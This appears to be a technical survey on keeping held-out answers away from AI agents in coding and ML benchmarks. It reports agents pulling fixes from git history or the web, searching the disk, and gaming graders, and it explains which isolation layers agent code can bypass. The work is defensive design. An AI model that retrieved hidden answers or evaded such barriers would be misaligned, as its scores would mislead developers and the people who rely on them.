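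Zheng and colleagues measured how much the leftover history affected scores by running eight models on the 300 tasks before and after removing it, with the same agent software each time. Their standard setup blocks all network access except the connection to the language model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the history. Without the history, Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points, or 24 tasks. Kimi 2.6's score fell by 5.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0.

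Each configuration ran only once, so a difference of two points could easily be chance. The pattern across models is more convincing because none of the eight scored higher after the clean-up. If the history made no difference and each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen in about one experiment in 256.

### When one route closes

A fix for a bug in public software usually exists both in the project history and on the web. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example of each route and concludes that disabling only one is insufficient. In one case, before editing any code, the agent decided to look for the original fix and found it with a single search of the history.

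*Avalon-M1* contains direct evidence that agents switch to the web when the history is removed. After the developers scrubbed the history from one set of repair tasks, the agent fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest. In another set, 11 of the 19 perfect rewards came from network fetches. During training, these rewards would have taught the agent to use the web instead of the history.

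Even if an agent has no network access, it may still find copies of held-out data in the repository's history or on the disk. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training an agent on about 280 SWE-bench tasks in containers with no network, calls sealing the network "necessary but not sufficient".

To close both routes, Gui pruned the later commits, blocked the network and made the environment read-only. Gui then ran nine models three times on each of 20 hard problems from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Nearly every model still searched for the answer. The agents typically began with honest work and turned to the history when that stalled. If they found nothing there, they searched Git's internal storage and then the rest of the disk. They did not search for the answer on two of the simpler tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label.

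All of these were attempts, since there was nothing left to find. Gui's categories also include some honest work. Listing installed packages falls into the most severe category, but Gui acknowledges that it was a sensible step in a task about a failed build. It was the only entry recorded for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Gui suggests that models learn to search this way in training environments that leak the answer. This fits the rewards in *Avalon-M1*, but Gui's experiment didn't test the explanation.

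### How much of a score depends on retrieval

Jain's study for Cursor estimates how scores change when both routes are closed at once. It began by auditing 731 runs by Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same kind. A language model read each run without seeing whether it had passed, and judged that 63 percent of the successful runs had retrieved the fix rather than derived it. Agents looked the fix up on the public web in 57 percent of the runs and extracted it from the bundled history in 9 percent. In Wang and colleagues' runs the history was the main source, so a designer can't assume that the most common route in one benchmark will be the most common in another.

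Jain then replaced each project's history with a single commit, restricted network access to a list of package registries, and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Jain reports smaller drops on SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Model | Drop on SWE-bench Pro | Drop on SWE-bench Multilingual |
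|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |
| Opus 4.8 | 14.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 points | 7.5 points |

The audit's 63 percent is the better guide to how often an agent retrieves answers, but the 14.1-point drop better indicates how far retrieval inflates its score. If 63 percent of Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieval, those runs contributed about 55 points of its 87.1. If the model could solve none of those tasks without retrieval, its score would have dropped to about 32 percent. It dropped to 73.0, so the model apparently could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks on its own. This assumes that the auditor classified the runs correctly and that the restrictions stopped all retrieval.

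Jain calls the drop a proxy for the combined effect of the leaks. Because the study sealed the history and restricted the network at the same time, it can't separate their effects. The restrictions also removed legitimate help, such as documentation and the project's earlier history, which could lower scores too. The same restrictions lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than a point on either benchmark, which suggests that this effect is small. However, a newer model might make more use of documentation and so lose more without it.

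The size of the drop also varies with the setup. In Jain's runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.7 lost between 1.6 and 5.1 points, depending on its effort setting. Zheng and colleagues found a loss of 8.0 points when they removed only the history. The two studies used different agent software and prompts, and Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told them not to stop working.

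Cursor sells a coding agent, and Jain uses these results to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, which makes a self-serving bias less likely. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it ranked ninth of 18 model configurations under the usual conditions and last under the strict ones. A customer relying on the usual score would have ranked it above several configurations that did better without access to the fixes.

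### Egress control

An agent can still find a public fix when only a few known sites are blocked. *The Verification Horizon* lists issue trackers, package archives and ordinary web pages among the places where agents look, and an agent in Jain's study found a benchmark mirror that displayed both the hidden tests and the solution. Egress control therefore works best when it denies by default. All traffic from the workspace goes through a proxy, a program that forwards requests, and the proxy refuses any address that isn't on a short allowlist.

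The usual entries on the list are package registries, the sites from which developers install libraries. Registries also leak held-out data, because they carry later releases of the project the agent is supposed to repair. CAISI had left the network open for installing dependencies in its runs, so a package installer could reach the newer code that o3 looked up. Jain's setup also allows registries, and Jain describes that part as a best-effort control.

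If the designer knows in advance which packages the agent will need, the simplest way to avoid this leak is to install them all before the episode and then close the network completely. *Avalon-M1* describes a more flexible arrangement for tasks that need some network access. Each workspace has its own rules, which can allow or refuse particular hosts, paths and types of request. The network is open while the environment downloads what it needs, and the rules tighten before the agent's first command. Because the rules can apply to individual paths, the proxy can refuse requests for the target project while the registry remains available.

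Where the rules are enforced matters as much as the rules themselves. Wang and colleagues block online searches and package downloads by filtering the agent's commands. Such a filter catches only the forms of command that its author anticipated, whereas a network rule applies to any program that tries to connect. In *Avalon-M1*, agents had administrator rights inside the workspace and could rewrite almost any file there, so the developers put the rules in a proxy and a network policy outside it, where nothing in the workspace could change them.

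One connection usually has to stay open, because the agent's software must reach the language model. Zheng and colleagues block everything else. However, some model providers offer web search that runs on their own computers, so the replies can contain text from the open web even when the proxy allows traffic only to the provider. The designer has to switch such tools off in the request to the provider, or allow only requests that don't include them. Another option is to run the agent's software outside the workspace and send in only its commands. The workspace then needs no connection at all, and the software's installed packages are kept away from the agent.

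Designers should also test the block from inside the workspace before the first episode. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its cybersecurity evaluations had internet access, although the model had been told in its prompts that there was none. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company attributed the error to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. Anthropic's first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed other runs that had access. A test request to a forbidden address takes a few seconds and would reveal such a mistake at the start.

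Network rules can't remove what a model learned from public copies before the episode began. In a cricket-betting task in *Avalon-M1*, the agents' bets won 61.8 percent of the time, compared with the 57.5 percent implied by a well-calibrated market. The developers consider this consistent with the model remembering real results. Gui classes this kind of recall as honest work, because the knowledge was already in the model. A designer who wants to prevent it has to use newer or private material, or alter the old material. For an insurance simulation, the *Avalon-M1* developers changed the details of historical storms so that the agent couldn't identify the season.

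### Withholding too much

Any deletion can also remove something a competent engineer would use, and project history is the clearest example. A programmer repairing a bug often looks up when and why a line changed, which an agent working from a single commit can't do. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a narrower clean-up for SWE-Bench Pro that removes everything after the starting commit and keeps the earlier history. The current files stay identical, so any systematic fall in the score should come from losing the later history.

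Even the earlier history can contain an answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* points out that if a bug is a regression, meaning code that once worked and then broke, an older commit may contain the correct code. A programmer at the time could have consulted that commit, so reading it doesn't count as improper access under CAISI's definition. Removing the commit makes the task harder than the real job. Keeping it is reasonable if the score is meant to predict how well the agent repairs real software, but less so if the score is meant to measure how well the agent reasons about unfamiliar code.

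Researchers disagree about whether agents may read the commit history. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids it. If the software can't enforce the ban, the paper counts a successful run as a failure whenever the log shows a forbidden history command. Gui counts routine browsing of the history as honest, even if it turns up later commits. The same run could therefore count as a failure in one study and a legitimate success in the other, which makes their results hard to compare.

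The same work also bans web retrieval. It notes that some bug reports include links or images, so an agent without the web may not see the whole problem, but it treats a leak as the more serious risk. A designer could avoid most of this loss of information by saving the linked pages and images into the workspace in advance, after checking that none of them shows the fix.

A similar question in machine-learning tasks is whether to withhold the test inputs. Some legitimate methods learn from unlabelled data, including the cases they must predict. Suppose the bank in the credit-risk example receives applications in monthly batches, and this month's applicants have much lower incomes than the borrowers in the training set. A method that uses the whole batch can detect the shift and adjust for it without knowing who will repay. If the bank would have the full batch when it decides, hiding the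 test inputs rules out a method that would work in practice.

The designer can permit such methods in two ways without giving the agent the test set. One is to supply a separate batch of unlabelled loans from the same month, which the agent may study freely. The other is to have the agent submit a program that adapts to a batch of unlabelled inputs and returns predictions, which the grader runs on the test inputs after the agent has finished. The program then gets the information the bank would have, but the agent never sees the 2,000 loans that determine its score.

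## Blocking reads inside a shared workspace

A designer can't always delete held-out files or keep them somewhere else. In the credit-risk task, the grader runs on the agent's machine and needs `test_labels.csv` at the end of every episode, so the file has to stay there and something has to block the agent's code from opening it. On Linux, which most of these workspaces use, several layers can do this, from a few lines of Python inside the training program to a second operating system around the whole workspace.

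### The path of one read

Suppose the agent has added a line to `train_model.py` that opens `test_labels.csv`. Python passes the path to the kernel, the core of the operating system, in a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel. The kernel looks for the path in the file systems mounted in the workspace, meaning those attached to its directory tree. It then checks whether the program may read the file. If so, it returns a file descriptor, a number that the program uses for later reads.

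The table lists the layers roughly in the order the request reaches them. The user-space kernel or virtual machine in the last row surrounds the other layers.

| Layer | What the script gets | What the system logs by default | Can code in the workspace switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the Python process | An exception chosen by the hook's author | Whatever the hook writes | Yes |
| System-call filter | A chosen error code, or termination | Terminations, but few other refusals | No |
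| Missing mount | "No such file or directory" | Nothing | Only with privileges over the host |
| File permissions | "Permission denied" | Nothing | Yes, with administrator rights |
| Landlock | "Permission denied" | Some refusals | No |
| SELinux | "Permission denied" | Most refusals | Only if the policy allows it |
| User-space kernel or virtual machine | "No such file or directory" | Nothing about the file | Only by breaking out |

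The error returned for a blocked read affects what the agent does next. "Permission denied" usually confirms that something exists at that path. It also looks like a setup fault to a programmer, so an agent may try to repair the permissions as part of ordinary debugging. "No such file" gives the agent less to investigate or fix.

### A hook in the Python process

The Python design document *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed audit hooks, which Python has had since version 3.8. A hook is a function that Python calls just before certain actions, such as importing a module, connecting to a network address or opening a file. When a script opens a file, the hook receives the path and the mode (reading or writing). It can log the event, raise an exception that cancels it, or end the program. To deny reads, the hook compares the path with a list of held-out files and raises an exception if it matches.

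A hook runs inside the program, so it can record which line of `train_model.py` tried to read the labels. Dower complains that monitoring from the operating system can show that something happened but not what led to it inside the program.

The same position makes it a weak barrier. Dower states that the proposal is not a sandbox, an enclosure for untrusted code. People had tried many times to build one inside CPython, the standard version of Python, but "each past attempt has failed". A sandbox would have to remove features that Python needs for normal work. For example, Python can't import modules from their source files without compiling text into runnable code.

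Some people used hooks as a sandbox anyway. A 2021 hacking contest included a challenge built on them, and vstinner (2021) wrote on Python's issue tracker that it had led to several reports to the language's security team. Heimes (2021), the delegate for Dower's proposal, agreed that the documentation should explain what hooks are for and added that hooks may not fire late in a program's shutdown. Dower (2022) wrote the warning the next year in *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*, stating that "malicious code can trivially disable or bypass hooks" added from Python.

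This seems to contradict the original proposal's claim that nobody can remove or replace a hook. Python has no function for removing one, but the hook is stored in the memory of the program it monitors, so code that can write to arbitrary memory can change it. Dower advises installing security-sensitive hooks from C before Python starts, and removing or closely watching modules that allow such writes, such as `ctypes`.

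Removing `ctypes` from a machine-learning workspace is impractical because PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training neural networks, imports it. Such libraries also do much of their work in compiled code, and a compiled library that opens a data file by itself triggers no Python event. If the script starts a separate program, the files that program opens don't trigger one either, so Atinafu and Cohen's in-process logger misses them.

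A hook can stop a script from opening the wrong table by accident, and it keeps a useful log of ordinary reads. Dower considers detection more important than early prevention during an attack, because early blocking tends to push the attacker towards routes that are harder to detect. A designer can get both detection and prevention by using the hook only to log reads and having the kernel block forbidden ones.

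### System-call filters and tracers

Linux's seccomp mechanism can run a small filter program on every system call a process makes. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, and its result determines whether the kernel carries out the call, returns an error, ends the process or refers the call to another program. Child processes inherit the filter, so it also covers programs the training script starts.

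However, a filter can't protect one particular file. The program passes the file's path as a pointer, the memory address where the path is stored, and filters can't follow pointers, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. A filter therefore can't distinguish opening `train.csv` from opening `test_labels.csv`, and blocking both would also stop Python from loading its own modules.

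The filter can't read the path from the program's memory because the program could change the text after the check and before the kernel used it. According to the documentation, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox," but the filter is still useful for refusing whole types of call that training code never needs, such as mounting file systems or controlling other processes.

A filter can also pause the call and hand it to a second process, either a tracer (the tool a debugger uses) or a supervisor. Either can read the path from the paused program's memory, and both cover every program in the workspace, not only Python. But they have the timing problem that the filter avoids: if the supervisor approves the call and tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the path again, and the text may have changed. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* calls the supervisor mechanism "explicitly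 not intended as a method implementing security policy".

The same manual page describes a way for the supervisor to carry out the call itself. It copies the path into its own memory and checks it. If it allows the call, it opens the file and places the resulting descriptor in the paused program. The program can't swap the path between the check and the opening because both use the supervisor's copy. The designer also gets a log of every path requested. But the program runs slower because it has to wait for the supervisor each time it opens a file.

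### Mounts and accounts

A container's file system consists of the image it started from and any directories the designer mounts. If the label file is in neither, its path doesn't exist inside the container. The designer lists only the directories the agent needs, not the paths to block, so a forgotten file on the host stays out by default, although a forgotten copy inside the image is still readable.

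An administrator inside the container can reach the host's files only if the designer has granted extra privileges, such as access to the host's disks, or if the kernel, which the container shares with the host, has a flaw. Leaving the label files unmounted does not record attempts to read them, because the kernel treats a request for an absent file like one for a misspelt file name. A designer who wants to count attempts needs another layer to record them.

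User accounts can block reads without a container. Each process runs under an account, and each file has an owner and a set of permissions. If an account called `grader` owns the labels and no other account may read them, the kernel denies access to a training process running under the account `agent`, whatever language the program is written in. The kernel doesn't log the denial by default, but Linux's audit system can record failed attempts to open a file if the designer adds a rule for them.

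Anyone who can write to a directory can normally delete a file in it and put another in its place, whatever the file's own permissions. The labels should therefore be in a directory that the grader's account owns. The arrangement also fails if the agent has administrator rights, or if it can start a program that runs with the grader's rights and reads files on request.

### Landlock and SELinux

Two other kernel systems apply after the ordinary permissions and can only narrow them. The first, Landlock, lets a program restrict itself without administrator rights. The program lists the directories it will need and what it may do in each, and the kernel then refuses all other access of that kind (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). The restriction also applies to every program it starts afterwards. Nobody can lift the restriction, but a restricted process can add more.

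A launcher can use this to confine `train_model.py`. It allows reads of the Python installation, the source code and the training data, and then starts the script. If the script or any program it starts tries to open the labels, the kernel returns "permission denied".

Landlock rules can grant access but can't make exceptions. The kernel allows a read if any rule along the file's path grants it, so a rule that opens `/workspace` also opens `/workspace/test_labels.csv`. The designer therefore has to keep held-out files out of every directory the rules open. Many containers build their file system by stacking layers into one combined view, and Landlock treats each layer and the combined view as separate sets of files. If a rule opens the combined view, the agent can read a layer's files there even if no rule opens the layer itself.

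Landlock also can't yet restrict the calls that return a file's size and dates, so a script that can't open the label file can still confirm that it exists.

According to a second *Landlock* guide (Salaün, 2026), the kernel's log entry for a refused read gives the path and the missing right, and an accompanying entry gives the program and the error code. By default, the kernel logs refusals for the program that restricted itself, but not for any other program it then starts. If the launcher restricts itself and then starts Python, the kernel does not log Python's refused reads, which are the ones needed here, unless the designer has turned on logging for newly started programs. Even then, the audit system can drop entries when its queue is full.

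Landlock's trace events, a separate debugging facility, don't depend on those settings and include a running total of refusals. The total can include refusals unrelated to held-out artifacts, so someone has to check the paths to identify attempts to access those artifacts. In one of Salaün's examples, a command tries to overwrite a protected system file and the total comes to two, because the kernel also refused it write access to the terminal.

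SELinux gives every process and file a label, and a policy for the whole machine uses these labels to set which processes may read which files. A file keeps its label when somebody renames it or moves it within the same disk, so the same processes can still read it. A copy normally takes its label from the directory where it is created. SELinux also restricts administrators, unless the policy exempts them, and it logs both labels when it refuses access. But somebody has to write and maintain the policy, and many machines don't run SELinux. Debian and Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux, come with AppArmor instead, which bases its rules on file paths.

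### A second kernel

All the layers so far, except the Python hook, depend on a kernel that the agent's programs call directly, so a flaw in that kernel could let the agent bypass them. A user-space kernel such as Google's gVisor is an ordinary program that handles the workspace's system calls and passes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. A virtual machine adds more separation by giving the workspace its own complete operating system on simulated hardware. Abdelnabi and colleagues demand hardware-enforced isolation in hacking benchmarks, which suggests this kind of arrangement.

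A second kernel protects the labels only if they stay outside the environment it manages. If somebody copies `test_labels.csv` onto the virtual machine's disk, programs there can read it as on any other computer. An administrator inside the machine can also change the accounts and permissions that its kernel enforces. The host normally handles requests for disk blocks, not files, so it can't log refused reads by file name. gVisor can log the system calls it handles, including file paths.

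### Denying access only during training

The grader has to open the same file that the kernel blocks the training script from reading, so access must change between the two phases. The switch shouldn't be inside the training program. A Python hook could check a variable that records the current phase, but the agent's code shares the hook's memory and could change that variable. Landlock doesn't allow such a switch, because a restricted process can't regain access.

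The runner therefore stays unrestricted and starts a separate process for each phase. It runs training in a restricted process, waits for that process to end, and then starts the grader with different rules. This also works with accounts, by running training as `agent` and grading as `grader`, or with mounts, by giving the grader a second container that includes the labels.

Separate processes don't protect the labels if the agent's code runs in both. `evaluate.py` loads the classifier that the agent saved, and pickle, a common Python format for saved objects, can run code when a file is loaded. The agent's code would then run in a process that is allowed to read the labels. Splitting evaluation into two processes prevents this.

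| Process | Runs the agent's code? | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Training and validation data |
| Prediction | Yes | Saved classifier and test inputs |
| Scoring | No | Predictions and test labels |

The scoring process has to treat the predictions only as plain numbers, or the problem returns. The runner should also prevent the prediction process from handing over anything except its predictions. Otherwise, the prediction process could save the test inputs where the next round of training could read them. Once scoring is a separate process that needs only a file of predictions, it can move to another machine.

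### Copies and open files from an earlier phase

A lock like `train_deny`, which works only while the training script runs, leaves a gap because an agent with a command line does a lot of its work between training runs. For example, the agent might write a script before training that merges every table in the workspace into one cache file for faster loading, without intending to cheat. When training begins, the lock blocks `test_labels.csv` but allows the cache file, which contains the same labels under a path that nobody tagged.

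A program that already has a file open can also keep reading it after access is blocked, because the kernel normally checks permission when a program opens a file, not at each later read. According to Salaün, Landlock's restrictions don't apply to files that a process opened before it restricted itself. Changing a file's owner or permissions doesn't stop these reads either. A process can also pass an open file to another process. SELinux is a partial exception, because it checks again on a later read if the labels or the policy have changed since the program opened the file.

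None of these rules affect data already in memory. An interactive notebook that has loaded the labels still has them after reads are blocked. The labels may also be in the language model's context if a command printed them earlier. The 2,000 yes-or-no labels in the credit-risk task fit in 250 bytes, less than many error messages, and an agent that has seen them can write them into the training code.

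A rule could in principle apply to the data instead of the path by limiting where a process may write after it has read something secret. SELinux supports multi-level security policies, which stop a process that reads secret files from writing to less secret ones. These policies fit this problem badly because the grader has to read the labels and then give the agent at least a score.

Avoiding the open phase is simpler. The runner blocks access from before the agent's first command until the agent's last process has ended. Every process the agent starts is restricted from the outset and inherits no open files from the runner. If the agent gets several rounds of training and grading, the designer also has to keep the grader's temporary files out of the workspace, because a table of predictions next to the true labels would be another file that leaks those labels.

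### Administrator rights

Linux's administrator account, root, ignores ordinary file permissions, so separate accounts keep the labels secret only if the agent doesn't have root. But agents often need it, for example to install system packages or start services.

Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, argues for giving agents root access. Bercovich reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of programming and system-administration jobs that agents do at a command line. Terminal-Bench supports agents running as root or as ordinary users. Bercovich accepts that cheating is easier as root, but objects that restricted permissions make a task hard "in uninteresting ways", because the agent wastes time on them. One of Bercovich's own tasks required the agent to install Windows XP in a virtual machine and provide access to its screen through a web server on port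 80. Linux normally reserves that port for administrators, so an agent without root could fail for a reason unrelated to the installation.

Bercovich relies on experience rather than measurement, but the reasoning seems right for tasks where administration is part of the job. But it assumes that no secrets are on the machine. According to the same guideline, the agent can generally read anything that task authors put into the image. Tests belong in a separate directory, which the benchmark copies into the workspace just before it runs them. Until then, even an agent with root can't read the tests, because they aren't in the workspace.

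The arrangement becomes weaker when the tests arrive on the machine, because the agent has already had full control of it. Any program the agent left running may still have root privileges and could read the tests. In most tasks, the benchmark can end all the agent's processes before the tests arrive. It couldn't in the Windows XP task, which required the agent to leave the virtual machine running.

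Copying the tests in late keeps them secret during the episode but doesn't protect the integrity of the score, because an agent with root access may have changed the programs that the tests depend on. Bercovich cites an audit of five public benchmarks in which more than 15 percent of the tasks could be gamed, by methods ranging from faking the expected output to altering the standard library.

A designer can also give the agent root only inside the workspace. Linux can map a container's root account to an ordinary account on the host, so the agent can install packages in the container but has no special rights outside it. Landlock's file rules restrict even root processes, and its newest version can also limit which of root's powers a process may use. However, a process under Landlock's file restrictions can't mount file systems, which some administrative jobs require.

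If the agent has root, the labels should be behind a barrier that root in the workspace can't change, such as a missing mount or a virtual machine boundary. An agent that only edits and runs training code can usually do without root if its packages are already installed. Separate accounts then protect reasonably well against ordinary reads.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark's hardening experiment

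The drawback Bercovich describes should lower the completion rate of agents working under restrictions. The best evidence on this is Thaman's comparison of 13 models in an ordinary and a hardened environment.

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary environment | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Reduced file access only | 4.1% | Not given |
| All four measures together | 0.8% | 82.8% |

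The 82.8 percent completion rate comes from the environment with all four measures. Thaman gives only the shortcut rate for the runs that tested one measure at a time, so the experiment can't show how reduced file access affects honest work. If reduced access lowered completion and another measure raised it, the combined figure would hide both effects.

Shortcuts clearly fell, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 6.6 percentage points for the reduction. The effect on completion is less certain. Thaman describes 240 separately scored steps and 35 chains of steps per model, which makes 3,575 results if all 13 models attempted all of them. If each condition had that many independent results, the interval for the change in completion would run from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 1.3. The true interval is probably wider, because results from the same model and task tend to be similar.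 A loss of one or two points is possible, but a large loss is unlikely.

These agents also had little use for the rights they lost, because they worked without a network and with a fixed set of tools. Completion might fall further in tasks like Bercovich's, where the agent has to install and configure software.

Under reduced file access, the agent had a read-only directory with the inputs for the current step, an output directory and a scratch directory. The other workspace directories were not mounted, including one with decoys and the metadata from which o3 had copied its answers. The result is therefore better evidence for leaving directories unmounted than for blocking reads with permissions or Landlock.

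The fall from 6.5 to 4.1 percent reflects more than secrecy. It amounts to 2.4 points, but leakage was the main category in only 24 percent of shortcuts, or about 1.6 points, so the measure must have stopped other shortcuts too. One likely reason is that a read-only task directory also prevents tampering with the files in it. Some of the difference may come from how Thaman counted, because runs that involved both leakage and tampering were classed as tampering.

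The reported baseline of 6.5 percent also doesn't match the shortcut rates that Thaman lists for the 13 models, which average 4.6 percent. Their completion rates average 83.1 percent, close to the reported 83.2. Thaman doesn't explain the difference. The baseline may include some of the benchmark's harder task variants, where shortcuts were more common, but completion would then probably have been lower too. The main finding would still hold with the lower baseline, since a fall from 4.6 to 0.8 percent removes more than four-fifths of the shortcuts.

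Those harder variants matter to anyone considering leaving held-out files readable because a model has behaved well so far. They required more honest work but offered the same opportunities to cheat. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be chance on its own, but a rise in all 13 models could not. A model that leaves the label file alone in an easy task may open it in a harder one, whereas leaving the file unmounted blocks access in both.

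## Grading outside the workspace

In separate grading, the agent works without the held-out artifacts and submits specified outputs, which the runner scores in an environment the agent can't access. The workspace never contains `test_labels.csv`, so nothing has to block the agent from reading it there.

### From the agent's last command to the score

In the credit-risk task, separate grading works like this:

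1. The runner builds a workspace with the training and validation loans, the starter code and a written description of the metric. If the agent has to hand over predictions, the workspace also holds the test inputs.
2. The agent trains its classifier and writes its results to a path that the task specifies, such as `predictions.csv`.
3. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the runner copies out the file at that path and nothing else. It then shuts the workspace down.
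4. The runner starts a fresh environment from a clean image, with the grader and the labels in it, and adds the copied file.
5. The grader computes the score, and the runner stores it outside both environments.

System programs the agent replaced and processes it left running don't carry over to the second environment. The runner also doesn't need both a reported metric and a trusted one, since the only score comes from code the agent couldn't change. But the designer still has to search the agent's image for copies of the labels and control the network, because separate grading doesn't stop the agent from finding a copy elsewhere.

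Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks in containers, offers separate grading as a setting. The task's configuration file lists the paths to copy to the grader. According to Harbor's documentation, besides improving security, separate grading lets the designer install the grader's software in its image beforehand, which avoids failed downloads at grading time. The main limitation is that the grader has access only to copied files, not running processes. Separate grading therefore doesn't work for Bercovich's Windows XP task, which involves a running virtual machine.

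When developers train agents by reinforcement learning, the work from each attempt has to be handed to the grader separately. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes a setup that runs the grader once after each attempt. If grading happens in a separate environment, thousands of attempts require starting thousands of extra environments, and each adds some running time.

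### Predictions, a trained model or code

| The agent hands over | Held-out material it needs | What the grader does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Test inputs | Compares them with the labels | The agent can study the test inputs |
| A trained model | None | Loads the model and runs it on the test inputs | Loading a model can run the agent's code |
| Code | None | Runs the code, sometimes including the training | The agent's code runs next to the test inputs |

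Grading is simplest when the agent submits predictions. The grader checks that there is one valid number for each of the 2,000 test loans and compares these numbers with the labels, without running any of the agent's code. The drawback is that the test inputs stay in the workspace for the whole episode.

If the agent hands over a trained model, the test inputs stay out of the workspace too, but the grader has to load a file that the agent made. To do this safely, the grader can accept only a format that stores arrays of numbers and rebuild the model with the designer's code, which limits the agent to kinds of model the designer anticipated. The other safe option is to load the model in a process that has the test inputs but not the labels, as in the three-process split described earlier.

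Trained models can also be too large to hand over by default. Prime Intellect, a company whose software runs Harbor tasks, limits the files an agent hands over to 32 MiB by default and advises raising the limit for trained models. The default is enough for about 8.4 million parameters at four bytes each. A language model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each is more than 400 times the default limit.

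For a repair task, the agent has to submit code, since the repair is code. Submitting code also suits methods that adapt to a batch of unlabelled inputs. The grading environment then needs a closed network, so that the program can't send the inputs anywhere. The designer also has to limit what comes back to the agent, because error messages and scores carry information about the test data.

### Private labels in MLE-bench

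Kaggle hosts prediction competitions and often keeps their test labels private even after they end. When Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 finished competitions into tasks for agents in *MLE-bench*, they therefore had to make new test sets for most of them. They usually held out 10 percent of the public training data, and checked that Kaggle's example submission scored about the same on the new test set as on the original. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when *Praxist* reported results on all 75 competitions.

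The agent has up to 24 hours to submit a table of predictions. The grader compares the table with the private labels and awards a medal if the score would have earned one in the original competition.

A formatting mistake in the table can waste a whole episode, so Chan and colleagues gave agents a validation server that checks whether a submission is valid. Agents can use it any number of times, but it never returns a score. Human competitors on Kaggle can often make up to five scored submissions a day, and each score reveals something about the test labels. Even with the server, the best agent of 2024 produced a submission in 98.4 percent of runs but a valid one in only 82.8 percent. Chan and colleagues found that agents didn't always use the server, although the prompts encouraged them to.

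In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined MLE-bench with BenchJack, an automated system that looks for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. They found that the released code mounted the private answers in the agent's container. The labels were therefore less private than the design suggests, because their secrecy depended on barriers inside a shared workspace. The researchers' patch removed the mount and rewrote the validation server to compare each submission with a sample file, a check that doesn't require the labels.

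BenchJack still earned a gold medal in 74 of the 75 competitions after the patch. The new test sets came from public training data, so BenchJack could download the original files and match their rows to the test inputs. Its predictions in the remaining competition were also perfect, but they only tied the gold threshold, which the patched rules required it to beat.

Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that MLE-bench needs a test set with anonymous row identifiers. That would not be enough by itself, because BenchJack matched rows to downloaded data by their other columns where the identifiers had changed. Wang, Li and colleagues had left the network open so that the agent's software could reach its language model. Allowing only that connection, as Zheng and colleagues did for repair tasks, would block the download without changing MLE-bench's data.

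### Kaggle's code competitions

Kaggle withholds the test inputs in some competitions. According to a book published by Packt, it did this to stop competitors from scrutinising the test data. Competitors see a few example inputs and submit a notebook, a document that contains runnable code. Kaggle then replaces the examples with the real test set and runs the notebook. A competition can also limit the notebook's running time, external data and internet access, according to a copy of Kaggle's documentation on Hugging Face.

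Rerunning the code takes time. In *Kaggle Code Competitions*, a discussion on the fast.ai forum, a user reports waiting about five minutes for a score, apparently because Kaggle repeated the training. Competitions can avoid repeating it by letting competitors train in advance and submit a notebook that only loads the model and predicts, but then the grader has to load the competitor's model.

An agent that can't see the test inputs has to estimate its score from other data, which is hard if the test data is different. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes a Kaggle competition whose test set included community rules that didn't appear in the 2,029 training rows. The solution it presents held out one rule at a time, so each validation score measured performance on an unfamiliar rule. An agent can do this without the test inputs if the task description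 explains how the test data will differ.

### Tests that arrive after the agent stops

Terminal-Bench uses a simpler arrangement, late delivery, which adds the tests to the agent's container only after the agent finishes. The grader runs in that container, so it can examine running programs and files anywhere on the disk, and the designer doesn't have to specify outputs. But the agent may have changed the machine before the tests arrive.

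Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, describe detailed safeguards for this arrangement. Their benchmark has 60 tasks that imitate the work of senior software engineers. The grader, itself an agent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol), reads the record of the episode, runs the finished code and judges it against a hidden list of criteria.

| Stage | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| The agent works | The network reaches only the language model. The project has no history beyond the starting commit. The criteria are not in the container. |
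| The agent stops | The runner ends any processes the agent left behind and copies in the criteria. |
| The grader works | The grader ignores instruction files left by the agent. The network still reaches only the language model. The step that records the agent's changes doesn't trust the project's Git settings, which could hide an edit. |
| The runner records the grade | The grade comes from the grader's own output, not from a file the agent could have changed. A hash check confirms that nobody altered the grader program. |

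The runner ends leftover processes again after the automatic tests and after grading, presumably because running the agent's code can start new ones. It also flags suspicious signs, such as altered system packages or a reward file that existed before grading. In 44 of the 60 tasks, the grader receives results from automatic tests but treats them as evidence rather than as the score. The grader also sees the agent's changes, so it could notice if the agent had rewritten the tests.

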